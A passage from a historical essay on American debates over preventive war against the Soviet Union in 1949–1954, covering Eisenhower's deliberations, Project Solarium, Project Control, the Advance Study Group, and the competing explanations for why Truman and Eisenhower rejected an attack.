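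The Air Force dissented most strongly. It held that only weakness had restrained the Kremlin so far, called the CIA paper "dangerous" as a basis for policy, and wrote that "we are at war right now". Symington and Kenney were saying much the same. The dissent called for a national effort to keep permanent superiority over the Soviet Union, but it did not ask for an attack.

In the preventive calculation, the CIA's view implied that p, the chance of a later war, was fairly low and that its rise would depend partly on how well the United States protected its bombers. The Air Force's view implied that p depended almost entirely on Soviet strength, which was bound to grow. A president who accepted the Air Force view would have had a strong reason to act before 1953. None of the agencies had a source close enough to Stalin to establish which view was right.

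Later evidence mostly supports the CIA's judgement that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury considers that judgement vindicated. But the same office failed to foresee the invasion of South Korea in June 1950. Burr thinks the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to approve that invasion, while Holloway gives more weight to the Communist victory in China.

### Would a known date have changed the decision?

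Russell, Churchill and others had urged Washington to act before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In August 1949, an official who agreed with them would have thought he had almost four years left if he trusted the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, or about ten months if he planned around the earliest possible date. He would have had no warning of the first test, which the filters over the Pacific could detect only afterwards. The last chance to stop the first bomb by force had probably come during the Berlin blockade, while the reactor was making its plutonium, but no one in Washington knew of that deadline.

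An accurate forecast probably would not have led to war, though. Truman's objections to a preventive attack did not depend on when the monopoly would end, and a better forecast would not have given the Air Force enough bombs for a quick victory. According to Burr, the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, so advocates of an attack could keep making their case after the Soviet test, but they did not persuade Truman.

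A correct forecast might have mattered more to the policy Truman did adopt. If the CIA had told him in 1947 to expect a Soviet bomb in the summer of 1949, he might have ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and the review that became NSC 68 a year or two earlier. Even that is uncertain, because the Soviet test alone did not persuade him to pay for a build-up.

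## How Eisenhower reconsidered preventive war in 1953 and 1954

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 with a far larger atomic arsenal than Truman had during the monopoly. He had commanded the Allied invasion of France in 1944 and later NATO's forces in Europe, and he had campaigned on rolling back Communism. Airmen who had failed to interest Truman in a preventive war could reasonably hope that Eisenhower would be more receptive.

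Eisenhower also wanted Americans to think of the atomic bomb as a usable weapon. Chernus's *Candor And Korea* quotes the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, at which Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "the taboos which surround the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". He later refused to start a war even though he was willing to use the bomb in some circumstances.

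### The three strategies of Project Solarium

In the spring of 1953 Eisenhower set up Project Solarium, a secret exercise in which three teams each made the best case for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower (1953) asked Dulles to lend officials to the National War College for about six weeks. Under the plan attached to his request, the group would pose as a "Board of Review on National Security Education", and the experts it consulted would not learn what the project was for.

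George Kennan, who had recently retired from the diplomatic service, led the team that argued for containment. Major General James McCormack of the Air Force led the team assigned what *Solarium at 70*, a National Defense University study, calls a "line in the sand" policy. Vice Admiral Richard Conolly led the third. Lay (1953) summarised the three teams' instructions and reports in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*.

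| Team | Strategy it had to argue for | Attitude to general war |
|---|---|---|
| A (Kennan) | Containment, with steady forces and political pressure on the Soviet bloc | Do not materially increase the risk |
| B (McCormack) | A line around the Soviet bloc that its armies must not cross | Fight one if they cross it |
| C (Conolly) | Disrupt the bloc and try to break parts of it away | Accept a substantial risk |

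None of the three teams had the task of arguing for preventive war. Team B proposed to threaten Moscow, but demanded only that the Soviets stay where they were, which their leaders could do without humiliation. Team C came closest to the advocates of preventive war, because its members also thought time was working against the United States. They proposed to act on that belief mainly through subversion, propaganda and economic pressure. A general war might have followed, but they did not want Washington to start one.

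### The Soviet thermonuclear test

The teams presented their cases on 16 July. On 12 August, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan that got part of its energy from fusion. It exploded with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, about twenty times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The American fusion device of November 1952 had been about 25 times as powerful as the Soviet bomb, but it was the size of a small building. Soviet designers had made theirs small enough for a bomber to carry.

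The test mattered because it showed that Moscow could do the same damage with fewer bombs. The area a blast wrecks grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the bomb's energy, so a bomb twenty times as powerful wrecks about seven times the area. In the earlier hypothetical, Moscow needed 200 bombs to cripple the United States. If those were Nagasaki-type bombs, about 27 of the new ones would do as much damage to large cities. Moscow would still need one bomb for each small, scattered target.

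American planners had expected several more years before the Soviet Union could do crippling damage, and now had to wonder whether they had that long. Eisenhower had Robert Cutler, his national security assistant, ask the Atomic Energy Commission about Soviet thermonuclear capability. Strauss (1953), by then the commission's chairman, replied on 17 September in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*.

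### The memorandum of 8 September 1953

Early in September Dulles suggested a major effort to ease tension with Moscow, which might include withdrawing both sides' forces from Europe. Eisenhower replied in a memorandum on 8 September that the effort was worth making, but that the American public first needed to understand how dangerous the new weapons were.

He then considered what would follow if the effort failed. Soviet leaders knew what the weapons could do, so if they still refused any honest system of international control, Americans would have to assume that they meant to use the weapons. The United States could no longer plan to survive a surprise attack and mobilise afterwards, as it had after Pearl Harbor. It would have to be ready at every moment to do the enemy more harm than the enemy could hope to do in return.

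Eisenhower thought this readiness would deter an attack, but that the cost of keeping it up indefinitely would push the country into either war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

Read on its own, that sentence is as clear a case for preventive war as anything Ofstie or Anderson produced. But its premise is L, the burden of living beside an armed rival, rather than p, the chance of a later Soviet attack, and the damage that attack would do, which most advocates stressed. Eisenhower supposed that deterrence would work and still thought the United States might eventually have to fight, because permanent mobilisation would destroy the free society it was meant to protect.

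Eisenhower was probably showing Dulles where an unlimited arms race led, not proposing a war. The sentence is conditional on the failure of arms control, and he wrote it in reply to a plan for reducing tension. He did not ask for a study, a war plan or a date. Three months later he proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute fissionable material to an international agency for peaceful use, as one would expect of a president looking for a way out of the arms race.

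But Eisenhower was writing privately to his secretary of state, so he was not trying to frighten the public or impress a Soviet leader. He also did not call the conclusion absurd or immoral. The memorandum works as an argument for arms control only if a president might really reach that conclusion should arms control fail. It therefore gives some support to Trachtenberg's view that the shrinking American lead weighed heavily on the country's leaders. Eisenhower probably took the logic seriously and wanted to avoid the circumstances in which it would apply.

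### The council's discussions that autumn

The council met on 24 September to discuss the defence of North America. The State Department printed only extracts from the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), and these contain no mention of preventive war. They omit the first agenda item, for which two CIA officials and Strauss were present. The attendance list suggests that the item concerned the Soviet weapons programme, but the printed record doesn't include its subject.

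The discussion that does appear concerns the same dilemma as the memorandum. Eisenhower began with a recent test over Seattle in which a new B-52 bomber had left an F-86 fighter far behind, and asked whether fighters were still much use against bombers that flew so fast and so high. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought missiles might stop them. He had less faith in the proposed radar lines, because he guessed that an operator who started out 80 per cent efficient might be only 30 per cent efficient after months of watching empty skies in northern Canada. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, told the council that no programme could ever provide a complete defence.

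Eisenhower said that the council had been dodging the real problem, which was that it had found no way of meeting the Soviet threat without imposing ever greater controls on the economy and on people's freedom. He wanted to meet the threat without the United States becoming "a garrison state", and he called the situation a paradox. Arthur Flemming, who ran defence mobilisation, argued that Americans would accept whatever the government could show to be necessary. Eisenhower agreed, but this willingness was part of what worried him, because he thought that Americans would lose their way of life if they accepted such controls for long enough.

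In the memorandum, Eisenhower had considered war as a way out of this dilemma. At the meeting, he instead looked for a way to make the contest affordable, with a small military establishment that the country could maintain for a long time and expand quickly if necessary. He also agreed with Radford that Americans tended to underestimate how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to attack them. Both points weaken the case for preventive war, since a cheaper contest lowers L and a more difficult Soviet attack lowers p.

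The Joint Chiefs disagreed with Eisenhower about what the country could give up. According to minutes of 7 October in Foreign Relations of the United States, they had argued that the United States must defeat the external threat even if doing so changed the American way of life. George Humphrey, the secretary of the treasury, thought this at least put the issue clearly. He contrasted a policy for the long haul with a situation in which the United States might be compelled to attack the Soviet Union.

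By the end of October 1953 the National Security Council had a new basic security policy, NSC 162/2, which acknowledged that the Soviet Union might soon be able to deal the United States "a crippling blow". The council's minutes of 29 October record the final changes to the text and show what became of three ideas that could have led to a preventive war (National Security Council, 1953).

NSC 68, written by Nitze's team, had warned that 1954 would be the year of greatest danger. Joseph Dodge, the budget director, asked for an assurance that the new policy set no date by which the country had to be ready for war, and he got it. Without such a deadline, officials had less reason to ask whether they should act before it.

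The draft also said the United States would have to radically re-examine its "entire policy" towards Moscow if substantial evidence showed that the Soviet Union was likely to be able to destroy American atomic forces. It did not mention war, but a government that expected to lose its power to retaliate would have had few other options to consider. Strauss doubted that Washington would ever have such evidence or enough time to act on it. Eisenhower suggested continuous examination instead, and the council replaced the sentence with a requirement for regular reports.

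The council also limited its aims to preventing Soviet aggression, ending Soviet domination of other nations and controlling armaments. It did not seek "to dictate the internal political and economic organization of the USSR". A preventive war would have needed a larger aim, because a defeated Soviet government left in place could rebuild its forces.

Eisenhower told the same meeting that deterring war was even more important than winning one. He insisted on giving priority to the bombers that would retaliate and refused Cutler's offer to record the military's dissent.

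### Project Control

The Air Force was meanwhile looking for a way to use American superiority before it ended. Colonel Raymond Sleeper of the Air War College had been thinking about the problem since 1948, when he heard Kennan and Charles Bohlen object to an Air Force briefing on bombing Soviet cities. Kennan said the bombing would convince the Russians that Americans were barbarians and make them fight on indefinitely. According to Dean's *Project Control* (1984), Sleeper concluded that the Air Force had a war plan no political leader could use.

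Sleeper based his alternative on the way Britain had policed tribes in the Middle East from the air between the world wars. He thought American air power could control Soviet behaviour in a similar way, and from 1953 more than 100 officers studying at Air University helped him work out how. Scholars from Harvard, Princeton, Yale and elsewhere reviewed the results. The advisers included Orvil Anderson, who had lost his command in 1950 for recommending preventive war.

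The plan had three stages:

- **Persuasion:** American aircraft would patrol close to Soviet borders and fly deep into Soviet territory to take photographs. Washington would use this pressure, along with diplomacy, to seek the end of the Iron Curtain and the unification of Germany.
- **Pressure:** If persuasion failed, the United States would begin an atomic offensive, mainly against military targets and above all the Soviet long-range bombers. It would increase the force gradually until Moscow negotiated.
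- **Administration:** Air power would help to supervise the country afterwards, possibly under a new government.

Sleeper's officers assumed that the United States would keep its lead in bombs and bombers until at least 1957. After that, they thought, Moscow would no longer have to give way. They also wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that clear signs of Soviet preparations would justify a pre-emptive strike, much as the Crossroads board had proposed in 1947.

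The British example was a poor guide because the tribes could not bomb London. Gradual pressure was also poorly suited to destroying an air force, since the first raids would warn the crews of the surviving bombers to take off. The plan also aimed to help a new government into power, although the officers had concluded from their study of Russian history that the Soviet government's first priority was to preserve Communist rule. A government with that priority would be least likely to give in to demands that threatened its survival.

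Sleeper presented the plan to the Air Force's senior commanders in May 1954, and the secretary of the Air Force wanted it to reach the White House at once. That summer Sleeper briefed Wilson, Cutler, Radford and Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency. Radford was enthusiastic. He believed the United States had the military strength to carry out the plan and wanted to take it to the White House. But he thought it would be practical only if every ally agreed, and allies within range of Soviet bombers had little reason to agree.

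Dean writes that the proposals faded after Sleeper returned to a bomber unit later in 1954, while Redman (2012), in *Winged Defiance*, says they stalled at the State Department. Redman calls Project Control a preventive war strategy, while Dean presents it as an imaginative attempt at coercion with less force. Redman's label fits the second stage. Sleeper hoped, as Russell had, that Moscow would yield, but if it refused, the United States would have bombed Soviet airfields at a time chosen because the American advantage was running out.

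Redman also treats the project as part of a pattern of insubordination by Air Force leaders. His evidence from commanders' conferences and student essays shows that talk of preventive war continued in the service after Anderson's dismissal. But "insubordination" is a strong word for Project Control itself, because Sleeper took his plan to the president's advisers and dropped it when he failed to persuade them.

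### The Advance Study Group and the Army's objection

The most direct proposal of these years came in the spring of 1954 from the Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group, a small staff that looked at long-term problems. It suggested that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. The historian David Rosenberg quotes the group's paper in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983).

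This is the standard argument for preventive war, with the hydrogen bomb replacing the atomic bomb as the danger to forestall. "Precipitating" a war can include provoking the enemy into firing first. That would have spared Americans some of the shame that Nitze's team worried a surprise attack would bring, but it would also have given up the advantage of surprise. The officers asked their superiors to consider the idea, but the Joint Chiefs never adopted it as their advice to Eisenhower.

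General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected strongly to preventive war. He wrote that it was contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded, and that most Americans would find it abhorrent. Ridgway had commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and then succeeded Eisenhower at NATO, so he knew what soldiers on the ground would face in a European war. He also had an institutional reason to resist, since Eisenhower's emphasis on bombers was shrinking the Army, but his stated objection was one of principle.

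### The formal rejection and Eisenhower's reasons

Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war on 11 August 1954, when a reporter asked him about recent discussion of the idea in American newspapers. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, he defined a preventive war as a quick police action to avoid a terrible cataclysm later. He said such a war was impossible and asked how a war could be preventive if it left cities in ruins. When the reporter asked whether his reasons were only military, he replied that they were also moral and political.

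The council put the rejection into policy that winter. NSC 5501, the new statement of basic security policy that officials drafted in December 1954 and Eisenhower approved in January, said that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts ...". The clause on provoking war also ruled out what the Advance Study Group had suggested. Nitze's team had argued against preventive war in 1950, but NSC 5501 made the rejection an explicit rule.

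Eisenhower had ruled out preventive war but not pre-emption, and he did not give up the right to use atomic weapons first. At a White House meeting on 8 December, he said that if American troops were to stay in Europe, the United States must remain free to start using atomic weapons when those troops were under threat, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

Eisenhower's private reasons for opposing preventive war concerned its aftermath more than whether the United States could win. In July 1953, after hearing the Solarium teams, he told the National Security Council that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one". He asked what Americans would do with Russia if they won, since they had shown after earlier wars that they disliked occupying conquered territory. In March 1954 he told the council that an occupation would be far beyond the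 country's resources by the end of such a war.

That June Eisenhower put the question to a gathering of senior officers and officials at Quantico, Virginia. According to the diary of his press secretary, James Hagerty, he asked them to suppose that they could destroy Moscow, Leningrad and the other centres of Soviet power within a day: "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He said they would face a region stretching from the Elbe, in Germany, to the Pacific, without government or communications and full of starving people. That region included the East Europeans whom the war was supposed to free.

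Western Europe would have suffered too. In October 1953 the council accepted, much as Harmon's officers had warned in 1949, that the Soviets would initially capture a considerable part of it in a full-scale attack, even if the allies added the German divisions they were then planning. NATO would then have had to win that territory back.

Eisenhower's last reason for rejecting preventive war countered an argument in his own memorandum, where he had written that an endless arms race might lead to dictatorship and that this might be a reason to fight. But he also told the council in July 1953 that there would be no individual freedom after the next global war. Winning that war and then governing a ruined Russia would have required years of conscription, rationing and economic controls, which would have produced the garrison state he feared.

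In the invented example of the preventive calculation, raising the harm of living beside an armed rival from 5 to 12 points brought the total for waiting to 42, so attacking, at 40, became the better choice, as the memorandum suggested. But if war and occupation did the same 7 points of harm to American liberty, the total for attacking would rise to 47, and waiting would again be better. The threat to freedom is a reason to start a war only if the war would do less harm to freedom than the arms race, and Eisenhower believed it would do more.

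## Why the proposals were rejected

Truman and Eisenhower both explained in public why they would not start a war, but their public reasons may not have been the ones that decided them. Scholars have proposed the military odds, American morality, confidence that containment would work, and inattention as causes. Each of these would have left different evidence in the documents.

| Explanation | If it is right, the record should show |
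|---|---|
| An attack would have cost too much | Interest rising as the stockpile grew |
| Americans thought it wrong to strike first | Moral objections in private papers as well as in speeches, even when the military odds improved |
| Deterrence and containment would be enough | Interest rising when confidence in them fell |
| The government hardly considered the question | No serious study or decision, even at moments when war was an option |

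Many historians combine practical and moral explanations. Silverstone reviewed the main studies in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003). He reports that Buhite and Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), and Trachtenberg attribute the rejection to both practical obstacles and moral opposition, while George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), attributes it to American democratic values.

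### The cost of attacking a strong opponent

The most developed military explanation comes from *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), which presents a general theory of how states get the bomb. Debs and Monteiro argue that a state will attack a rival's nuclear programme only if the attack would be less damaging to it than living with the bomb it would prevent. They add that the rival can make the same preventive calculation. It can go on building if it sees that an attack would be too damaging for the attacker, but if it believes the threat, it will either give up the programme or risk an attack.

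In Monteiro and Debs's theory, how much a state would lose by starting a preventive war depends heavily on its rival's conventional forces. Weak states without allies want the bomb most but have the least chance of getting it, because a stronger enemy can stop them with few losses. The Soviet Union had no powerful protector, but it had a very large army. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro lists the Soviet programme among five that he and Debs examined in detail.

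Debs and Monteiro's theory explains how Stalin could build a bomb despite the American monopoly, which puzzled people like Russell. The Soviet army could occupy Western Europe, and that threat deterred an American attack on the bomb programme until the Soviet Union had atomic weapons of its own. The Harmon committee's finding that an atomic offensive would not stop the army's advance fits this explanation well. But the theory describes what a rational government would have done, and other evidence is needed to show that Truman rejected preventive war for that reason.

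Truman knew how weak his atomic force was. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him that the country had no bombs ready for immediate use. During the Berlin blockade, Silverstone writes, Forrestal and Vandenberg recommended that Truman consider carrying out the war plan Broiler, which called for about 100 bombs, twice as many as the country had, and might have caused seven million Soviet casualties. Broiler was a plan for a war that had already begun, so they may have been thinking of what to do if fighting broke out over Berlin.

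As the stockpile grew, the idea did find supporters in higher offices.

| Period | American bombs | Who raised the idea of striking first |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1945 and 1946 | 2 to 9 | Joint Intelligence Committee, Groves |
| 1948 | 50 | Ofstie, perhaps Forrestal and Vandenberg |
| 1950 | 299 | Louis Johnson, Matthews, Kenney, Anderson |
| 1953 and 1954 | 1,169 in mid-1953 | Eisenhower, the Advance Study Group |

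Within months of Japan's surrender, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served the Joint Chiefs, recommended an atomic strike if Soviet progress suggested a capacity for "eventual attack against the United States or defense against our attack". The Soviet Union would have met that condition by building good air defences. Louis Johnson, secretary of defense in 1950, argued for preventive war in private but avoided doing so in public.

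The trend fits the military explanation, but other details fit it less well. Officers proposed striking first even when the United States had hardly any bombs. The proposals also came in bursts. The stockpile grew steadily between 1949 and 1950, but public calls for war jumped after the invasion of South Korea, which changed American views of Soviet intentions. The United States was also probably less willing to start a war in 1946, just after a long one, than in 1950. Fading exhaustion would have produced the same slow rise in interest as a growing arsenal, so the dates do not show which one caused it.

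*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that military weakness cannot be the whole reason the proposals were rejected. Truman could have spent more on making bombs, and Washington and the Western European governments could have raised more troops. A president who wanted a preventive war would have prepared for one. On this view, the weakness was partly a result of the decision not to fight.

The objection is good but understates the technical difficulties. An ageing reactor and inefficient bomb designs limited production until 1948, and money alone would not have fixed either quickly. The same work also suggests that bombing might have forced a Soviet surrender, since Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs. But Japan was already losing the war, under blockade and without allies, and it had no army that could threaten Western Europe, as the Soviet Union did.

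### Pearl Harbor and the norm against striking first

*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives most weight to moral objections. After the Second World War, Americans saw themselves as a people who fought back when attacked, and they blamed wars on whoever started them. Pearl Harbor was their model of how an enemy behaved. To attack the Soviet Union, Truman would have had to make Moscow look like the aggressor. The first open Communist assault across a dividing line came in Korea in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet atomic test.

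The lack of a pretext helps to explain why the monopoly ended without a war and why the loudest calls for one came afterward. But it cannot have been the only obstacle, because Truman still refused after Korea gave him the grievance he had lacked, when the United States had about 300 bombs.

Many prominent people objected to preventive war on moral grounds. Stimson called it "worse than nonsense" and wrote that Americans would be "tragically miscast" as conquerors. John Foster Dulles, before he became secretary of state, called it "unthinkable". George Marshall, who replaced Johnson as secretary of defense in September 1950, argued that the moral advantage of not attacking outweighed any military gain from an attack.

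Such statements show what officials thought they ought to say. *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article on American grand strategy, distinguishes the rhetorical history of nuclear weapons from their operational and presidential histories, and warns that these often differ. Private papers are therefore a better test of officials' reasons, and they contain evidence on both sides.

The moral argument appears in documents not meant for the public. NSC 68, which was secret, described a surprise attack as morally corrosive. Ridgway's 1954 objection was also internal. Dulles wrote that no man should "arrogate to himself the power" to decide that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people.

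Truman strongly disliked the bomb. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Lilienthal recorded him saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and other unarmed people. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), describes Truman as possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. He also argues that Truman had not properly understood beforehand that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians.

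Truman's aversion to the bomb would have had the same effect as an aversion to starting wars, since the United States had no other way to attack the Soviet Union. He nevertheless enlarged the arsenal, approved the hydrogen bomb and sent complete weapons to Guam. In a private note of January 1952, when the Korean armistice talks were going badly, he sketched a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow and accepted that it would mean "all out war", with the destruction of Moscow, Leningrad and other cities. He never sent the ultimatum. He seems to have written the note to vent his anger, but it does show that the idea was not unthinkable to him.

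Eisenhower's papers are even harder to reconcile with a firm moral rule against preventive war. Silverstone quotes the notes of a National Security Council meeting on 24 June 1954, at which Eisenhower returned to "the very grave question" of whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He reminded the council that he had raised it more than once before, never facetiously, so it is hard to dismiss his memorandum of September 1953 as a passing thought. Seven weeks after the meeting, he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war.

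Silverstone concludes that Eisenhower's objections were practical. By 1954 an attack could not have prevented Soviet retaliation that would kill millions of Americans, Eisenhower did not see what to do with the world after victory, and Congress could not meet, debate and declare war in secret. This conclusion is slightly overstated, because Eisenhower told reporters that his reasons were moral and political as well as military. But in private he treated preventive war as an open question, which would be surprising if he had rejected it on moral grounds.

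Some advocates also made a moral case for preventive war. Burnham wrote that striking was "morally obligatory" if war was coming anyway and a sudden blow would shorten it and save lives. In his memorandum, Eisenhower wrote of a duty to future generations. Bernard Brodie later replied that preventive war meant slaughtering millions of mostly innocent people on the "inherently unprovable assumption" that American safety required it.

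Burnham and Brodie disagreed about ethics less than it seems. Burnham assumed that a later war was certain, while Brodie denied that anyone could be certain of it. Their moral dispute therefore depends on how likely a later war was, which is also what divided Kennan from the advocates of attack. For someone who thinks a later war unlikely, the moral and strategic arguments for waiting are nearly the same.

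The norm also affected how people talked about preventive war. Gentile observes that American leaders were "often cryptic" in advocating it, because it offended the ideal of never throwing the first blow. Johnson, for example, did not advocate it in public. More people may therefore have favoured an attack than the documents show, but their caution is evidence of the norm, since they would have had little reason to hide a view that carried no shame.

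### Public opinion and the democratic explanation

The political scientist Randall Schweller turned the moral explanation into a general claim about democracies. According to Silverstone's summary, Schweller's 1992 article held that only non-democratic great powers had ever launched preventive wars. Schweller argued that voters, who bear the burden of war, are reluctant to accept it for a danger that may never arrive, and that a democratic government must in the end respect its people's moral values. A leader who fights a preventive war also has little to gain at the next election, because he cannot prove that a later war would otherwise have happened.

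Gallup polls give some idea of what American voters thought about the Soviet Union and preventive war. In the autumn of 1947, Gallup found that three-quarters of Americans believed the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world. It asked the questions closest to preventive war later. Most of the figures below are in Silverstone's paper. Gallup has republished the August 1950 poll, and the December answers are in Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006).

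| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | "Do you think the United States should declare war on Russia now?" | Yes 15%, no 79% |
| August 1950 | Should the United States use the atomic bomb in Korea? | Yes 28%, no 60% |
| December 1950 | What should it do if China keeps sending troops into Korea? (open question) | Use the atomic bomb if necessary, but not on Russia, 26%; attack Russia 2% |
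| August 1954 | Should it fight Russia "now while we still have the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs"? | Agree 13%, disagree 76% |
| October 1954 | Can the West live more or less peacefully with Russia, or is a major war bound to come? | Peace 23%, war 64% |

The August 1954 question describes preventive war almost exactly, and about six people rejected the idea for each one who agreed. Support was slightly lower than support for declaring war had been in July 1950, although the stockpile had roughly quadrupled by the middle of 1953. The two questions were worded differently, so the small drop means little, but there is no sign that a larger arsenal made the public more willing to go to war.

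In the polls of 1950, the public was also more willing to use the atomic bomb than to start a war with the Soviet Union. After China entered the Korean War, a quarter of Americans suggested, unprompted, using the bomb, but only one in fifty suggested attacking the Soviet Union.

Silverstone infers that Americans rejected preventive war because they never gave up hope that a major war was avoidable, but his own figures count against this. If 64 per cent thought a major war was bound to come and 76 per cent opposed fighting now, at least 40 per cent must have held both opinions (64 + 76 − 100 = 40). That figure is approximate because the polls were about seven weeks apart and used different samples. Even so, a large share of the public accepted the main premise of preventive war, that a major war was coming, and still opposed starting one.

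Gallup did not ask respondents why. They may have thought it wrong to attack first. They may have preferred a war in ten years to a war next week, since people often put off what they dread. Or they may not have believed that waiting would make things much worse for them. People who doubted that Soviet bombs would reach them had no reason to fight a war to stop them. In another Gallup poll, reported by Time and taken when Washington was warning that the Soviet Union had enough bombs to ravage the country, only 17 per cent thought the Russians could atom-bomb the United States, and 72 per cent thought they could not.

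The public wanted strength combined with negotiation. In early 1950, 73 per cent thought the United States should try to make the hydrogen bomb, and within a couple of weeks 68 per cent favoured trying to reach an agreement with Moscow to control atomic and hydrogen bombs. In the spring of 1953, 78 per cent favoured a meeting between Eisenhower, Churchill and the new Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov. Truman and Eisenhower both followed a policy close to this.

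It is less clear that public opinion constrained them. A surprise attack leaves no time for public debate, and NSC 68 expected most Americans to rally once fighting began. Truman sent troops to Korea without asking Congress to declare war, so the constitutional obstacle that worried Eisenhower was not absolute, although defending a country under attack is much easier to justify than attacking one. Voters could punish a president afterwards, but Truman announced in March 1952 that he would not run again. He did not attack in his remaining ten months in office, even though he had no election of his own to lose, his arsenal was growing fast, and many Americans blamed Moscow for the unpopular war in Korea.

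### Allies and their airfields

By early 1948 Britain had given up its formal right of consent to the use of atomic weapons, but American bombers' dependence on British airfields soon restored much of its influence. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill publicly confirmed that the two governments would decide jointly on any use of these bases in an emergency. An American president who wanted to begin a war from Britain would have needed the British prime minister's consent, and London would have been the first target of retaliation.

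No prime minister in office seems likely to have done so. In 1950 a careless remark by Truman about the bomb was enough to bring Attlee to Washington. Churchill had wanted a showdown while in opposition, but the hydrogen bomb frightened him. Silverstone cites a conversation, some months after Eisenhower's memorandum of September 1953, in which Churchill said that if the West really believed the Russians meant to destroy it, "perhaps we ought to take action" before they had as many bombs as America. Eisenhower answered that this ought to be considered. Churchill was then pressing for talks with Moscow, so he probably meant to show what the hard line implied and did not expect Eisenhower to take him literally.

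Allied views did not always count against war. In the June 1954 meeting, Dulles warned that the allies might not tolerate a tougher policy for long, which prompted Eisenhower to ask whether the country should get ready to fight. If the alliance was going to weaken, allied support was another American advantage that would not last.

The arrival of intercontinental bombers does not show whether allied consent was the decisive obstacle to preventive war. If it was, interest in preventive war should have revived once American bombers could attack from bases in the United States. But large numbers of intercontinental jet bombers arrived only in the second half of the 1950s. By then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and could deliver some of them, which gave the United States another reason not to attack.

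### Confidence that waiting was safe

People who expected containment to work saw no need for a preventive war, and Truman seems to have been one of them during the monopoly. According to the historian McGeorge Bundy, quoted by Silverstone, Truman firmly believed that the United States could "remain decisively superior for years". If he was right, the country was not about to lose its advantage, and he would have thought Ofstie and Anderson's urgency misplaced.

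Confidence in deterrence and in American superiority explains the timing of the debate better than the size of the stockpile does. Calls for war grew louder after North Korea invaded the South in 1950, which made deterrence look unreliable, and not after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which left American superiority intact. The Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953 threatened that superiority, and President Eisenhower then raised preventive war in his own memoranda.

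But the explanation does not fit the decisions well. Truman kept the war within Korea even in the winter of 1950–51, when containment seemed to be failing. Eisenhower, by contrast, considered in his memorandum whether the cost of permanent readiness might justify war even if deterrence succeeded.

Like him, Dulles thought in 1953 that the United States could not keep up with the Soviet Union indefinitely, because a free government could not take as much from its people as a tyranny could, and the attempt would "bust us". But Dulles argued from this for "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions", and for a time the two men drew different conclusions from the same forecast. Dulles's moral objection to preventive war may partly explain the difference, though he may just have had more faith in diplomacy.

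Silverstone has since made a stronger strategic argument against preventive war. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), he says that in most historical cases the attacker created the danger it feared by leaving behind hostility and a desire for revenge. Eisenhower came close to this argument when he asked what anyone would do with a ruined Russia, but there is little evidence that Truman thought in those terms.

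### Did Truman ever face the question?

*Historical Trends on Preemption* finds it remarkable how few responsible people proposed using the atomic monopoly to preserve it, and says nobody seriously contemplated doing so in this period. This is broadly true of Truman before 1950. He never answered the advocates directly, and Silverstone calls his response "lackadaisical". He concentrated on international control of atomic energy. He ordered no crash programme to build a force that could win a preventive war, and there is no known record of him deciding what to do about the Crossroads board's proposal.

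He had reasons for not attending to it. Forecasts put the Soviet bomb years away, and Washington was buying up the world's known uranium. The hope that this would keep the bomb from others may have made harsher measures seem unnecessary. *Historical Trends on Preemption* finds the first reason inadequate. Governments today worry a great deal about nuclear programmes that might produce a weapon in five or ten years, so a Soviet bomb expected in the early 1950s should have been close enough to deserve a study.

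Inattention is a much weaker explanation for the military, because the Joint Intelligence Committee, Groves, the Crossroads board and Ofstie all raised the subject before August 1949. It does not explain the years after 1950 at all. NSC 68 considered war as one of four possible courses, Truman rejected it in a broadcast, and Eisenhower repeatedly raised it with the National Security Council.

Even for the monopoly years, inattention to preventive war may have resulted from the other causes, since people do not usually commission studies of things they consider out of the question. Truman may have ignored preventive war because he thought it wrong, because he knew he had few bombs, or because he expected to stay ahead, and the documentary record would be equally thin in each case.

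### The comparison with Iraq

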